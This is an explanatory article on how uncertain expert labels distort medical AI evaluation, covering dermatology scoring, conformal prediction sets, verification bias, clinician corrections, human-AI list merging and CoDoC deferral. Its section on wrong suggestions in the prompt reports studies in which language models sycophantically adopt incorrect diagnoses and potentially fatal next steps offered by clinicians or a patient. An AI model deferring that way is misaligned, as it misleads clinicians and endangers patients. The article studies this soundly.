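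System A's top three diagnoses for this lesion were atypical naevus, haemangioma and ordinary naevus. System B's were haemangioma, ordinary naevus and melanoma. Both lists contain haemangioma, so a conventional test would mark both systems correct. But under the Plackett–Luce model, system A's list contained the leading diagnosis in 70% of samples and system B's in all of them. B's list differs from A's only in having melanoma instead of atypical naevus, so melanoma must have led in the 30% of samples that A missed. Under PrIRN, A scored 0.52 and B 0.99, so melanoma led in almost half of the samples.

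The 30% is how often melanoma comes first, not the patient's chance of having it, because melanoma may also have a high probability in samples where haemangioma narrowly leads. The score also doesn't reflect how much worse it is to leave out melanoma than a harmless mole, so a system that omitted a harmless condition with the same 30% certainty would lose the same amount.

### Results for 419 conditions

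Stutz and colleagues tested four classifiers that chose among 419 skin conditions using three photographs per case. At a medium level of reliability, annotation certainty was well below 1 for at least a quarter of the cases. System A's top-three accuracy over the whole test set differed by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favourable samples. Scores against a single answer were typically higher than the adjusted scores and did not show this variation.

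All four classifiers scored far lower on set accuracy than on ordinary accuracy, and their ranking changed. They were often poor at naming the second and third most plausible conditions. Their lists could therefore frighten a patient by including an unlikely disease, or could omit a dangerous one.

Doctors often need to know only how dangerous a condition is, so the researchers also grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk. Grouping raised annotation certainty, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk category. This makes measures such as "accuracy on high-risk cases" hard to define. The disputed lesion belongs among the high-risk cases if melanoma comes first, but not if haemangioma does. If the stored answer were "haemangioma", the high-risk results would not include system A's failure to list melanoma.

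Two American dermatologists reviewed some of the least certain cases with the researchers. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a little to annotators' mistakes. The review was small and informal, but it suggests that more annotators would not have settled most of these cases.

The detailed results come from the July 2023 preprint. The revised paper, published in *Medical Image Analysis* in 2025, keeps the same framework and both statistical models but describes the overestimate of performance more cautiously. The preprint called it severe, while the revised abstract puts it at "several percentage points". The 4-point range is the spread among possible adjusted scores, not the gap between those scores and the conventional one.

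The preprint said that the data were not public, but Papers with Code's *Dermatology ddx dataset* (2024) lists a later release with the dermatologists' rankings and the systems' predictions for 1,947 cases. Other researchers can use it to recalculate the scores, but it has no photographs, so they can't look at a lesion to judge whether a disagreement was reasonable.

### Who decides how far to trust the annotators?

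The reliability setting affects the result, and Stutz and colleagues leave the choice to the user. They suggest asking an expert who helped design the labelling task, or estimating reliability from the ratings. If neither works, they recommend reporting results for a range of values.

A developer has an incentive to choose a high reliability value, because accuracy generally rose with reliability in the preprint's tests. Unlimited reliability gives the conventional score. The "quarter of cases" figure also depends on the reliability value, and the preprint omits the exact values because they aren't comparable between the two models. It would be better if someone other than the developer set the value, or if the developer at least published it before seeing any system's score.

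Test data can help researchers choose the setting. If six dermatologists have labelled each case, researchers could split them at random into two groups of three and count how often the groups put different diagnoses first. If the groups differ in a quarter of cases, a setting that implies 98% certainty for groups of three is too high. Asking experts to label some cases twice would also help, because pathologists who reread melanoma slides often changed their diagnoses.

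However, this kind of check measures only how consistent the annotators are. If all six make the same mistake about a type of melanoma, both groups will agree and the data will support a high reliability. A single reliability setting also gives a resident and a senior specialist the same weight.

### When an expert scores like a coin toss

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, argue that disputed cases can hide the difference between a good system and a poor one. They assume that the majority label is the correct answer, that labels for different cases are independent, and that another expert would choose the majority label as often as the panel did. If three of five radiologists see a finding, a sixth should match the majority with probability *p* = 0.6. For *N* such cases,

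expected accuracy = *p*, with standard error √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*).

An expert reading 100 cases where panel agreement (*p*) is 0.6 has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80% or more. With *p* = 0.9, the chance is 99%. Answering yes-or-no questions by coin toss scores 50% on average at any level of agreement, so the expert's expected advantage over chance falls from 40 percentage points at *p* = 0.9 to 10 at *p* = 0.6 and zero at *p* = 0.5.

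The researchers tested this on 500 chest X-rays from CheXpert. Five radiologists had labelled the images and three others had read them, which allowed a fair comparison with the general-purpose models the researchers ran. The table shows accuracy for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, and for an enlarged heart.

| Split among the five radiologists | Support devices: other radiologists | Support devices: Gemini 3 | Enlarged heart: other radiologists | Enlarged heart: Gemini 3 |
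|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 67% | 62% | 66% | 63% |
| 4–1 | 90% | 77% | 79% | 72% |
| 5–0 | 98% | 72% | 98% | 91% |

Gemini 3 looks almost as good as a radiologist at finding support devices on the X-rays that split the panel 3–2, but it is 26 points worse on those with a unanimous label. Disputed cases could also mislead developers choosing between models. Gemini 2.5 appeared to beat Gemini 3 on the 3–2 X-rays, while Gemini 3 was better on the unanimous ones.

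The result for support devices is convincing because 345 X-rays had a unanimous label and almost half were positive. The evidence for an enlarged heart is weaker because only about six of the 162 X-rays with a unanimous label were positive. Elangovan and colleagues emphasise the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases a reader finds with the share of positive calls that are correct. For an enlarged heart, the radiologists scored 0.68 and Gemini 3 scored 0.66 across all the X-rays, but they scored 0.70 and 0.35 on the unanimous ones. With so few positive cases, a couple of images could change that gap considerably.

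They also stratified published results for about 200,000 mammography examinations. No independent doctor had read these, so they simulated one by picking at random from the labels given by the doctors who had set the reference standard. This guaranteed the simulated doctor a score of 100% on the unanimous cases. The AI's disadvantage was larger on those cases, but the simulation can't test whether a real doctor would behave as the theory assumes.

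The assumption that experts match the majority equally often on positive and negative cases is also doubtful. In the study of fractures and other findings outside the lungs, clinicians agreed far more about absent findings than about present ones.

The coin-toss argument applies to an expert who votes as the panel members do, but not to a model that has learned to predict the majority. In the rash example, a system that always answered "eczema" matched a large panel on all forty disputed photographs, while an individual dermatologist would have matched it on about 24. The system would appear to outperform the dermatologists even though it had no more information about the patients. On disputed cases, a majority label can make a weak system look as good as an expert, or better if the system has learned the panel's habits.

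Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, especially when experts score below about 80%. Gitau similarly argues that, for bone-marrow cells, a good average can hide failures on the abnormal forms most common in aggressive disease. But developers shouldn't discard the disputed cases, because a tool that reads only clear images well may be of little use to an experienced doctor. A larger test also helps, because the 10-point gap between an expert and a coin flip is easy to miss with 100 cases but obvious with 1,000.

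### Giving a set of diagnoses instead of one

If a photograph can't settle a diagnosis, a system can return every diagnosis that remains reasonably likely. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing how many to include, so that the set contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any classifier. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) describes the usual procedure:

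1. Set aside calibration cases with known answers, and give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the system assigned to the correct diagnosis.
2. Choose the tolerated error rate α. With *n* calibration cases, sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new patient, include every diagnosis whose score is no higher than that threshold.

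With 99 calibration cases and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. For a lesion with probabilities of 0.5 for haemangioma, 0.3 for melanoma and less than 0.15 for every other diagnosis, the set would contain haemangioma and melanoma.

The method requires the new patient and the calibration patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the calibration scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th lowest calibration score. Exchangeability may fail if a hospital calibrates the system on one population and uses it on another.

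For a yes-or-no question, a set that contains both answers marks the case as undecided. *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) applies the method to outlines of structures in medical scans and calls the undecided parts of the image a "don't-know" band. A set can sometimes be empty, although the paper states that it never can. If an answer needs a probability of at least 0.6 to enter the set, neither answer qualifies in a 50–50 case, so the software needs a rule for empty sets too.

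The 90% refers to the labels the developer used for calibration. Suppose 30% of a group of similar lesions are malignant, and a well-calibrated system gives each lesion a probability of 0.7 for benign and 0.3 for malignant. If majority vote labels them all benign, every calibration score is 0.3, and a diagnosis needs a probability of at least 0.7 to enter the set. Each patient's set therefore contains only "benign", which matches the majority label every time but the true diagnosis only 70% of the time.

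*Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023), by six of the researchers behind the dermatology study, demonstrates this with artificial data whose true labels are known. Sets calibrated on majority-vote labels contained the true label significantly less often than intended. The remedy, called Monte Carlo conformal prediction, draws several labels for each calibration case from the probabilities of the possible answers and calibrates on all of them. In the lesion example, about 30% of the drawn labels would be "malignant", with a score of 0.7. The threshold would rise to 0.7, and the set would contain both diagnoses.

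Several labels from one patient give less information than labels from several patients, which weakens the mathematical guarantee. According to *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the Monte Carlo method guarantees coverage of only 1 − 2α, or 80% for a target of 90%. The paper restores the guarantee to 1 − α by replacing the quantities used in the proof with others called e-values.

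Neither method can correct the experts' mistakes. The researchers know the true probabilities in the artificial data, but for skin photographs they have to estimate them from dermatologists' answers. If most dermatologists overlook the same cancers, the sets can cover the dermatologists' opinions at the chosen rate and still miss those cancers.

The coverage is also an average over all patients. If 80% of cases are clear and the sets contain the right answer for 98% of them, overall coverage can reach 90% even if the sets contain the right answer for only 58% of the disputed cases. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for a safety check in gallbladder surgery, which requires the surgeon to expose certain structures before cutting. When the researchers calibrated decisions to an average risk, using a panel's majority as the reference standard, errors were concentrated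 in cases where the panel had disagreed. A hospital should therefore ask for coverage at each level of agreement as well as overall.

### Panels, biopsies and follow-up

All the methods so far can work with only a panel's answers. A panel is useful as a reference standard because it can label every case, including the harmless-looking ones that nobody would biopsy, and because its members can work from the same photographs as the system.

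A panel's shared answer is a poor test of its own members, because each of them helped to set it. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* addresses this with a leave-one-out comparison, which requires separate diagnoses from each of three dermatologists. The researchers could use only 78 of the 318 cases that all three had found gradable. The dermatologists had been less confident about these 78 than about the excluded cases, so the results probably understate how well both people and models would do on the full set.

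Shared mistakes are a bigger problem. Cino and colleagues measured how well dermatologists agreed with the stored labels. Histology had confirmed most of the labels whose source the researchers could trace. Kappa was 0.61 on ordinary images but only 0.08, barely better than chance, on images that all five neural networks had misclassified. The dermatologists still agreed somewhat with one another on those difficult images (κ = 0.275, compared with 0.456 on the ordinary ones). If their majority opinion had been the reference standard, a network could have received credit for making the same mistake as the experts.

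Biopsy can reveal diagnostic mistakes, but pathologists have to interpret the tissue. Lionetti and colleagues cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was around 0.5 between observers. For the most ambiguous lesions, pathologists may disagree about the biopsy just as other experts disagreed about the original diagnosis.

The choice of whom to biopsy can distort a test even more. Suppose 1,000 patients each have one suspicious lesion, and 50 of the lesions are melanomas. A system flags 40 of the melanomas and 190 of the 950 benign lesions, so its sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and its specificity (the share of benign lesions it clears) are both 80%. Doctors biopsy 90% of the lesions it flags and 10% of the others.

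| | Melanoma on biopsy | Benign on biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the system | 36 | 171 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 76 |

If the developer counts only biopsied lesions, sensitivity appears to be 36 out of 37, or 97%, and specificity 76 out of 247, or 31%. The system looks almost perfect at finding melanoma because nine of the ten melanomas it missed were never biopsied. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It can arise even if doctors never see the system's output, since they tend to biopsy the same lesions the system flags.

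If the doctors had chosen lesions at random within each group, the developer could correct for this by dividing the flagged results by 0.9 and the unflagged ones by 0.1. That would give 40 melanomas found and 10 missed, and so the true sensitivity of 80%. But the estimate of missed cancers would then depend on a single melanoma. In practice, doctors choose the lesions that worry them most, so the same weighting would exaggerate the number of missed cancers. Biopsying harmless-looking lesions at random would remove this bias, but many patients would reasonably refuse.

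Follow-up avoids unnecessary surgery and can, in principle, cover everyone. But a slow-growing cancer may not cause concern within six months, the limit in the DERM study, and some patients move away. Linking records to a national cancer registry over several years would find more of these cancers, though by then the developer may have replaced the system being tested.

Treatment also hides outcomes, because once a surgeon removes an early melanoma, nobody can learn whether it would have spread. If researchers label patients by whether they later become ill, they could count this patient as healthy, and a system that had correctly recommended the operation would appear to have raised a false alarm.

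A developer can check the system's answers against tissue results for lesions that doctors remove, long follow-up for others, and the full set of answers from a panel of dermatologists where neither exists. The developer should report results separately for each kind of evidence, because an overall accuracy figure would mix detection of cancer with agreement with the panel.

For some diseases, even an operation doesn't give a definite diagnosis. In endometriosis, tissue resembling the lining of the womb grows elsewhere in the body. *The problem with the ‘truth’* points out that scans, surgeons' reports and histology often disagree about whether a patient has the disease. The article recommends recording a likelihood of disease that reflects these conflicts, instead of a yes or no.

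## What happens when an unsure clinician corrects the AI?

Clinicians who correct an AI system in use may also need to record a likelihood instead of a yes or no. If the software accepts only "present" or "absent", a clinician who is 40% sure of a finding will probably enter "absent", which can turn a positive diagnosis into a negative one. Entering 40% avoids this, but a model trained only on definite answers may handle the number badly. Clinicians can express doubt to language models in ordinary words, but these models often adopt a wrong diagnosis that a clinician suggests. Most of the evidence comes from stored labels, crowdworkers and simulated clinicians, so we know more about how models respond to uncertain input than about what doctors would enter.

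### How a correction changes the diagnosis

When a clinician corrects a finding in a concept-based model, the model repeats only its second step, which computes the diagnosis from the findings. Suppose the diagnosis depends on one finding, *c*, which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The model computes a score, *s* = −1 + 3*c*, and the logistic function turns it into a probability of disease, 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*)).

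| Value the clinician enters | Score | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 |

A clinician who is 60% sure that a finding is present gets a diagnostic score of 0.69 if she can enter that uncertainty. If she has to choose, she gets 0.88 for "present" or 0.27 for "absent". With a cut-off of 0.5, answering "absent" changes the diagnosis from positive to negative. Rounding to the nearer answer doesn't always prevent this. If she is 40% sure, entering 40% gives a positive diagnosis, but rounding down to "absent" gives a negative one. The same happens for any belief between one-third and one-half.

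The 0.69 isn't quite right either. If patients with the finding have a 0.88 chance of disease and patients without it have a 0.27 chance, a clinician who is 60% sure of the finding should estimate the chance of disease as 0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 0.27 ≈ 0.64. The gap is small here, but with a steeper score of −5 + 12*c*, the model returns 0.90 for an input of 0.6, while the weighted average is 0.60. The software could avoid this by running the second step once for each possible answer and taking the weighted average of the results. But ten doubtful findings would need 1,024 runs, and the clinician would have to say how likely each combination was.

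### Unsure corrections on digits, X-rays and birds

Earlier tests used an "oracle", a user who is always certain and correct. Collins and colleagues used an unsure user instead. They tested concept bottleneck models, which pass only the probabilities of the findings to the second step. They also tested concept embedding models, which keep more detail from the image by representing each finding with a longer list of numbers.

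Their first task used artificial images made of ten handwritten digits, each a zero or a one. The model had to count the ones, and each digit was a finding that a user could correct. To create doubt, the researchers blended each digit with its opposite and changed its label to match. A setting called δ controlled how much they blended the digits. At δ = 0.6, the label for a one could fall anywhere between 0.4 and 1, and at δ = 1 the labels were random. The second task used chest X-rays from CheXpert. The model had to use 13 other labels to predict whether an X-ray was free of abnormalities, and the researchers added the same kind of artificial doubt to those labels.

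Models trained on definite labels gained much less from unsure corrections than from certain ones. The benefit dropped even when there was little doubt, and steeply at δ = 0.6. Some of this loss is unavoidable, because an unsure answer contains less information. But training the models on uncertain labels restored part of the benefit, so some of the loss must have occurred because the models hadn't been trained on values between 0 and 1. Such training often helped even when users' level of uncertainty differed from that in the training labels. Collins and colleagues describe a "sweet spot", because training with too much uncertainty made the models worse, presumably because labels that are close to random contain little information about what a finding looks like.

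The researchers report in a supplement that the remedy made little difference with CheXpert's own "uncertain" labels, partly because only 5% of the labels were uncertain. The value entered for an uncertain finding during use mattered more. Entering 0 made the finding look the same as an absent one, and corrections worked better with every other value the researchers tried. However, an "uncertain" label could reflect an error by the software that extracted it rather than a radiologist's doubt.

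The researchers studied real human doubt using a collection of bird photographs. The model identifies each bird as one of 200 species from features such as wing colour and beak shape. The original annotators had marked their answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely", so the researchers had to decide what probability "probably" stood for, and their choice sometimes changed the model's accuracy dramatically. They also had to decide how to distribute the remaining probability. An annotator may be unsure whether a beak is dagger-shaped or pointed but certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every shape made corrections much less useful.

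The researchers then asked 89 crowdworkers to give probabilities directly. Each worker dragged bars on a chart for 28 groups of features in two photographs. The workers tended to understate small probabilities and overstate large ones. When the researchers entered these answers as corrections, some changed the AI's answer from the wrong species to the right one, and others did the reverse. The researchers also tried a procedure that was given the right species and always chose the most helpful remaining correction. Accuracy rose quickly at first, but the last few corrections lowered it. Training on uncertain labels recovered only part of the loss.

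No clinicians took part in these tests. Doctors' corrections could work better than those tested, because dermatologists know skin lesions better than crowdworkers know birds and would correct the findings that looked wrong to them. Most of the experiments picked findings at random. The finding that a model trained on definite answers may mishandle a "60%" should still carry over to medicine.

### When a true correction makes the diagnosis worse

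A model trained on probabilities may perform worse when it is given definite corrections. In *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound*, Bunnell and colleagues (2024) used probabilities to train the step that predicts cancer from the findings, then replaced them with definite expert labels. A minimal set of corrections raised the AUC for cancer from 0.863 to 0.885, but correcting everything lowered it to 0.839. Bunnell and colleagues think this happened because such definite values were rare in training. The confidence intervals overlap, but full correction lowered the AUC for every version they corrected. Corrections also helped less in a version with a "side channel", which lets information from the image bypass the findings.

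A true correction can do harm even if the model handles every value well. Suppose the log-odds of cancer for a breast lesion are −1 + 3*a* + 3*b*, where *a* is 1 if the lesion has a spiky margin, *b* is 1 if there is a shadow behind it, and each is 0 otherwise. The lesion is malignant and has a spiky margin but no shadow. The model misses the margin and reports a shadow that isn't there. The two mistakes cancel out, so the model still correctly gives a 0.88 probability of cancer. A radiologist who is sure about the shadow but unsure about the margin removes the shadow and leaves the margin alone. Her correction is true, but it lowers the probability to 0.27. An unsure clinician is more likely to cause this problem because she has a good reason to correct only some of the findings.

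Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, studied such partial corrections with expert descriptions of breast-ultrasound images. They measured how much each correction raised or lowered the model's loss, which is its penalty for a poor prediction. A rise counted as harm and a fall as useful gain:

average loss after correction = average loss before correction + harm − useful gain.

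If a model ignored every correction, corrections could neither harm nor improve its predictions. Lai and colleagues compared models trained to do well on average across possible corrections with models trained for the worst case. When both started from the same prediction, worst-case training reduced harm but lost more of the useful gain in all 21 comparisons. A hospital that chose a system only for its low rate of harmful corrections could therefore get the less helpful one. A senior reader had settled disagreements between the annotators, so the experiment left out the kind of doubt a clinician would have.

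Other medical studies report clear benefits, but they assume the clinician knows where the AI is wrong, which a real clinician would not. In *NeRD* (2026), a skin-lesion system's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 85.8% after an average of 2.26 corrections in each of 73 cases. But *NeRD* corrected only cases that the system had misdiagnosed, so no correction could make a right diagnosis wrong. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) corrected only findings known to be wrong, which raised the AUC by 0.139 for lung nodules but only 0.011 for masses. The paper calls this an idealised test and recommends trying the system with radiologists who choose what to correct.

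Clinicians also have limited time, so someone has to decide which findings they should check. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) caps the number of corrections and selects the findings most likely to change the prediction. This makes sense if the clinician is always right, but a finding that is hard for the model may be hard for the clinician too. Collins and colleagues therefore suggest considering both the model's and the clinician's uncertainty when choosing what to ask.

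### A wrong suggestion in the prompt

Chatbots built on large language models accept free text instead of having boxes for individual findings. A clinician can type "I think this is sarcoidosis, but I'm not sure", and the model processes the suggestion together with the patient's history.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of good and misleading suggestions on 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study ran eight models at 21 settings, which differed in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model first listed possible diagnoses from the case alone. It then received the case again with a clinician's list of diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert version of this list included the correct diagnosis, and the misleading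 version left it out.

With the expert list, the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis rose by an average of 20.4 percentage points, with significant gains at all 21 settings. With the misleading list, it fell by an average of 5.4 points, with significant drops at 14 settings. GPT-4o had the largest drop, at 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro barely changed. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without reasoning and between 1.7 and 4.4 points at higher reasoning settings. Extra reasoning made no consistent difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

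On these averages, sharing a list improves the model's answers if the list contains the correct diagnosis more than about one time in five (5.4 / (5.4 + 20.4) ≈ 0.21). But this calculation overstates the benefit to patients, because part of the gain comes from the model repeating a diagnosis the clinician already had, while the loss occurs when the clinician has missed the diagnosis and most needs the model to find it.

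The misleading version also recommended next steps that an inexperienced clinician might suggest, and other clinicians had rated these steps for potential harm. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that could lead to death, while Gemini 3 Pro, at its highest reasoning setting, repeated 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues ran each model 20 times and found that keeping only the steps a model recommended in more than half of its runs cut the average for potentially fatal advice from 32.1% to 5.3%. A hospital would need to check that this filter doesn't also remove good advice that a model gives only some of the time.

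Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also helped. Lopez and colleagues report that this recovered accuracy lost to misleading lists and preserved the benefit of expert lists for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Clinicians are often overconfident about hard cases, so if they had to add the warning themselves, they might leave it out when they most needed it. A developer could try adding it automatically to every clinician's suggestion, since it didn't cancel the benefit of a good list.

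Attributing a wrong diagnosis to an expert makes chatbots more likely to adopt it. Geduk, Çapar and Hasırcı (2026), in *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology*, gave five chatbots 200 cases involving the mouth and jaw, half of them with images. They presented each case in three ways: with no suggestion, with a remark that the finding "is thought to be associated with" a wrong diagnosis, and with the same diagnosis attributed to a specialist radiologist. Overall accuracy fell from 58.8% with no suggestion to 35.5% with the specialist's opinion. The odds that a chatbot would adopt the wrong diagnosis were 2.92 times as high with the specialist's opinion as with the vague remark. Gemini 3's accuracy had one of the largest falls, from 65.0% to 32.5%, and DeepSeek V3.2's had the smallest, from 59.5% to 44.0%.

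The chatbots' stated confidence gave little warning of this. On average, it fell only from 89.6% to 76.7%, and when the wrong diagnosis came from a specialist, it was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

These figures probably exaggerate how often a specialist's opinion would mislead a chatbot in a clinic, because the specialist in the study was always wrong. Giving weight to a radiologist's opinion is often sensible, but the study scored any deference to the specialist as a failure. The researchers also turned off the chatbots' reasoning features and asked each question only once. The vague remark and the specialist's opinion differ mainly in who is speaking, so comparing them doesn't show what would happen if the same specialist said she was only 60% sure. Geduk and colleagues cite a preprint in which models went along with the user in only 7.1% of cases, and did so most often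 with vulnerable users such as medical students, not with authorities.

A speaker without authority can also change a model's diagnosis. In an example from *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient suggests an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome", and within one turn the model replaces its correct first diagnosis with it.

Lopez and colleagues gave GPT-4o the reasoning of real clinicians from a trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. GPT-4o shared at least three diagnoses with the clinician in 8.3% of runs before seeing the clinician's reasoning and in 79.4% afterwards. More overlap doesn't necessarily mean worse answers, but it does make the second opinion less independent. The trial's own system avoided some of this by having the clinician and the AI assess the case separately before the AI compared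 their answers.

### Building one list of diagnoses together

If a clinician and a model form separate opinions, someone has to combine them. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) start with the clinician's list of possible diagnoses and let software remove some and add others. The clinician can list more diagnoses when she is less sure, so she doesn't have to put a number on her doubt.

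The method aims for the shortest average list that meets two requirements. When the clinician's list contains the right diagnosis, the software may drop it in at most a share ε of such cases. When the clinician has missed the right diagnosis, the software must add it in at least a share 1 − δ of such cases. Noorani and colleagues call dropping a right diagnosis "counterfactual harm" and adding a missed one "complementarity". They prove that the best rule uses two cut-offs on the model's probabilities, one for diagnoses on the clinician's list and another for the rest.

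Suppose the software keeps a diagnosis the clinician listed if the model gives it a probability of at least 0.05, and adds an unlisted one if its probability is at least 0.30. A dermatologist lists haemangioma and ordinary naevus. The model gives haemangioma 0.50, melanoma 0.35 and naevus 0.03, with the rest spread over other conditions. The software removes naevus and adds melanoma, so the joint list is haemangioma and melanoma.

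To set the cut-offs, developers need past cases with a clinician's list and a known answer. They divide the cases by whether the list contained the answer, then apply conformal prediction separately to each group. If a clinician misses 10% of diagnoses, a set of 200 cases includes only 20 that developers can use to decide when the software should add a diagnosis. A better clinician leaves fewer of these cases, which makes it harder to measure whether the software can help when she is wrong.

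The table shows how often each list contained the right answer and how many answers it had on average.

| Task | Source of the "human" list | "Human" alone | Joint list | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in very noisy pictures | Crowdworkers' two most common answers | 80%, 2.00 | 90%, 1.49 | 91%, 1.65 |
| Diagnosis with GPT-5 | Top diagnosis from a rule-based program | 71%, 1.00 | 91%, 1.59 | 91%, 1.76 |
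| Diagnosis with GPT-4o | Top diagnosis from a rule-based program | 71%, 1.00 | 90%, 2.84 | 88%, 4.64 |

The joint lists were shorter than the AI's own lists at about the same accuracy, and much shorter with the weaker model. But no doctor contributed to the medical results. The patient records were synthetic, and the "human" diagnoses came from the rule-based system used to create them. That system's mistakes may differ from the model's more than a doctor's would, which would make the joint lists look more useful than they are. In a third task, predicting crime rates, the researchers made the "human" estimates by adding random noise to the correct answers.

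The method also treats every diagnosis as equally important. If a dermatologist lists melanoma and the model gives it a score of 0.03, the software in the example removes it. The limit on removed diagnoses is an average over all cases, so the software could meet it while removing melanoma more often than harmless conditions. A hospital could set a separate limit for dangerous diseases or prevent the software from removing them.

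In a follow-up, *Multi-Round Human–AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) let the person and the AI revise their lists over several rounds of conversation. The medical test again used synthetic patients. GPT-4o-mini played the doctor and saw the patient's age, sex and first symptoms, while another language model had the remaining evidence. When the researchers allowed the AI's lists to omit the right diagnosis more often, the simulated doctor abandoned correct diagnoses more often.

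A second experiment tested fifty real people, but on counting shapes in cluttered pictures rather than on diagnosis. Each person gave a range of three numbers, saw the AI's list and could then change the range. In one version of the software, people whose first range included the right number dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the AI's list included it and in 35.3% when the list left it out. Part of this difference may arise because the AI left out the right number more often in hard pictures, where people would have been more likely to change their minds anyway. Comparing versions of the software is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to them at random. People dropped the right number more often with the version that let the AI omit it more often.

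This method adjusts its cut-offs after each case, once the right answer is known. If the AI wrongly omits an answer, it becomes more likely to include answers in later cases. The average error rate after *T* cases is provably at most the chosen limit plus (1 + η) / (η*T*), where η is the size of the adjustments. With η = 0.05, the added term is 21 percentage points after 100 cases and about 2 points after 1,000. The error rate is averaged over all cases, so if clinicians list the right diagnosis in half of them, a 5% limit allows the AI to omit it in 10% of that half.

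In the shape-counting task, the correct answer was always known. A dermatology clinic may wait weeks for histology results and gets them mainly for suspicious lesions, so cut-offs based on these results would mostly suit patients doctors were already worried about.

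## When should the AI hand a case to a clinician?

Merging a clinician's list of diagnoses with a model's requires both to assess every patient. A hospital can instead let the AI decide some cases alone and pass the rest to a clinician, which is called deferral. The AI should hand over a case when a clinician is likely to do better on it, by enough to justify the clinician's time. Being unsure isn't reason enough for the AI to hand over a case, because the clinician may be even more likely to get it wrong. Researchers have tested this rule mainly on old records. A large Swedish trial of AI in breast screening used a different rule and sorted women by their risk of cancer.

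### Comparing errors on the same cases

For a case *x*, let *L*(*x*) be the expected loss, meaning the average harm from wrong decisions on cases like it. Let *t* be the cost of the clinician's time, in the same units. The AI should hand over the case if

*L*clinician(*x*) + *t* < *L*AI(*x*).

Overall error rates can't replace these two losses. Suppose an AI errs on 30 of 100 hard cases, while clinicians err on 35 of those same cases but only 20% of all cases, because most are easier. Handing over the hard cases would add five errors. If we used the clinicians' overall rate, we would wrongly expect it to prevent ten.

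The rule also depends on which errors the AI and the clinicians make. In the earlier excision example, missing a cancer does 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. Suppose the same weights apply here, the AI's 30 errors are 5 missed cancers and 25 false alarms, and the clinicians' 35 errors are 2 missed cancers and 33 false alarms. The AI's loss is 5 × 19 + 25 = 120 and the clinicians' is 2 × 19 + 33 = 71. Handing over the 100 cases still adds five errors, but it reduces the loss by 49 units, so it is worth doing if each reading itself adds less than 0.49 units of loss, or about half a false alarm.

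Nobody can observe the expected loss for one patient, so developers have to estimate it from similar past patients. How well a deferral system works depends largely on which patients it treats as similar.

### How CoDoC chooses which cases to defer

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues designed CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) at Google as an add-on for diagnostic systems that a hospital cannot modify. CoDoC treats patients as similar if the AI gave them similar scores. They described it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022), a version of which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

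CoDoC needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease according to a biopsy or another test. It never uses the image. According to Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, a few hundred cases are typically enough. The procedure has four steps:

1. Developers choose the score above which the AI reports disease, and decide how much sensitivity matters compared with specificity.
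2. For each range of scores, the software estimates how much sensitivity and specificity would change if clinicians decided instead of the AI.
3. It smooths these estimates across neighbouring scores and marks the ranges where clinicians have the advantage.
4. When a new patient's score falls in one of those ranges, a clinician reads the image without the AI. Otherwise the AI's answer stands.

Suppose the past cases include 200 women with cancer and 10,000 without. In one range of scores, the AI would recall all 310 women for further tests, though only 10 have cancer. Clinicians recalled 8 of the 10 and cleared 240 of the other 300. Deferring these cases to clinicians would lower sensitivity by 2/200, or 1 percentage point, and raise specificity by 240/10,000, or 2.4 points. CoDoC would defer them if the developers gave both measures equal weight, but would leave them to the AI if the developers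 valued a point of sensitivity three times as highly as a point of specificity.

Smoothing is useful because cancers are rare in screening. For British mammograms, CoDoC learned its deferral ranges from 12,169 cases, of which only 243 were cancers. Without smoothing, many ranges can fit the past cases equally well, and the developer has no good way to choose among them. Smoothing made almost no difference with the larger datasets but gave better results on an American dataset with only 26 cancers for tuning.

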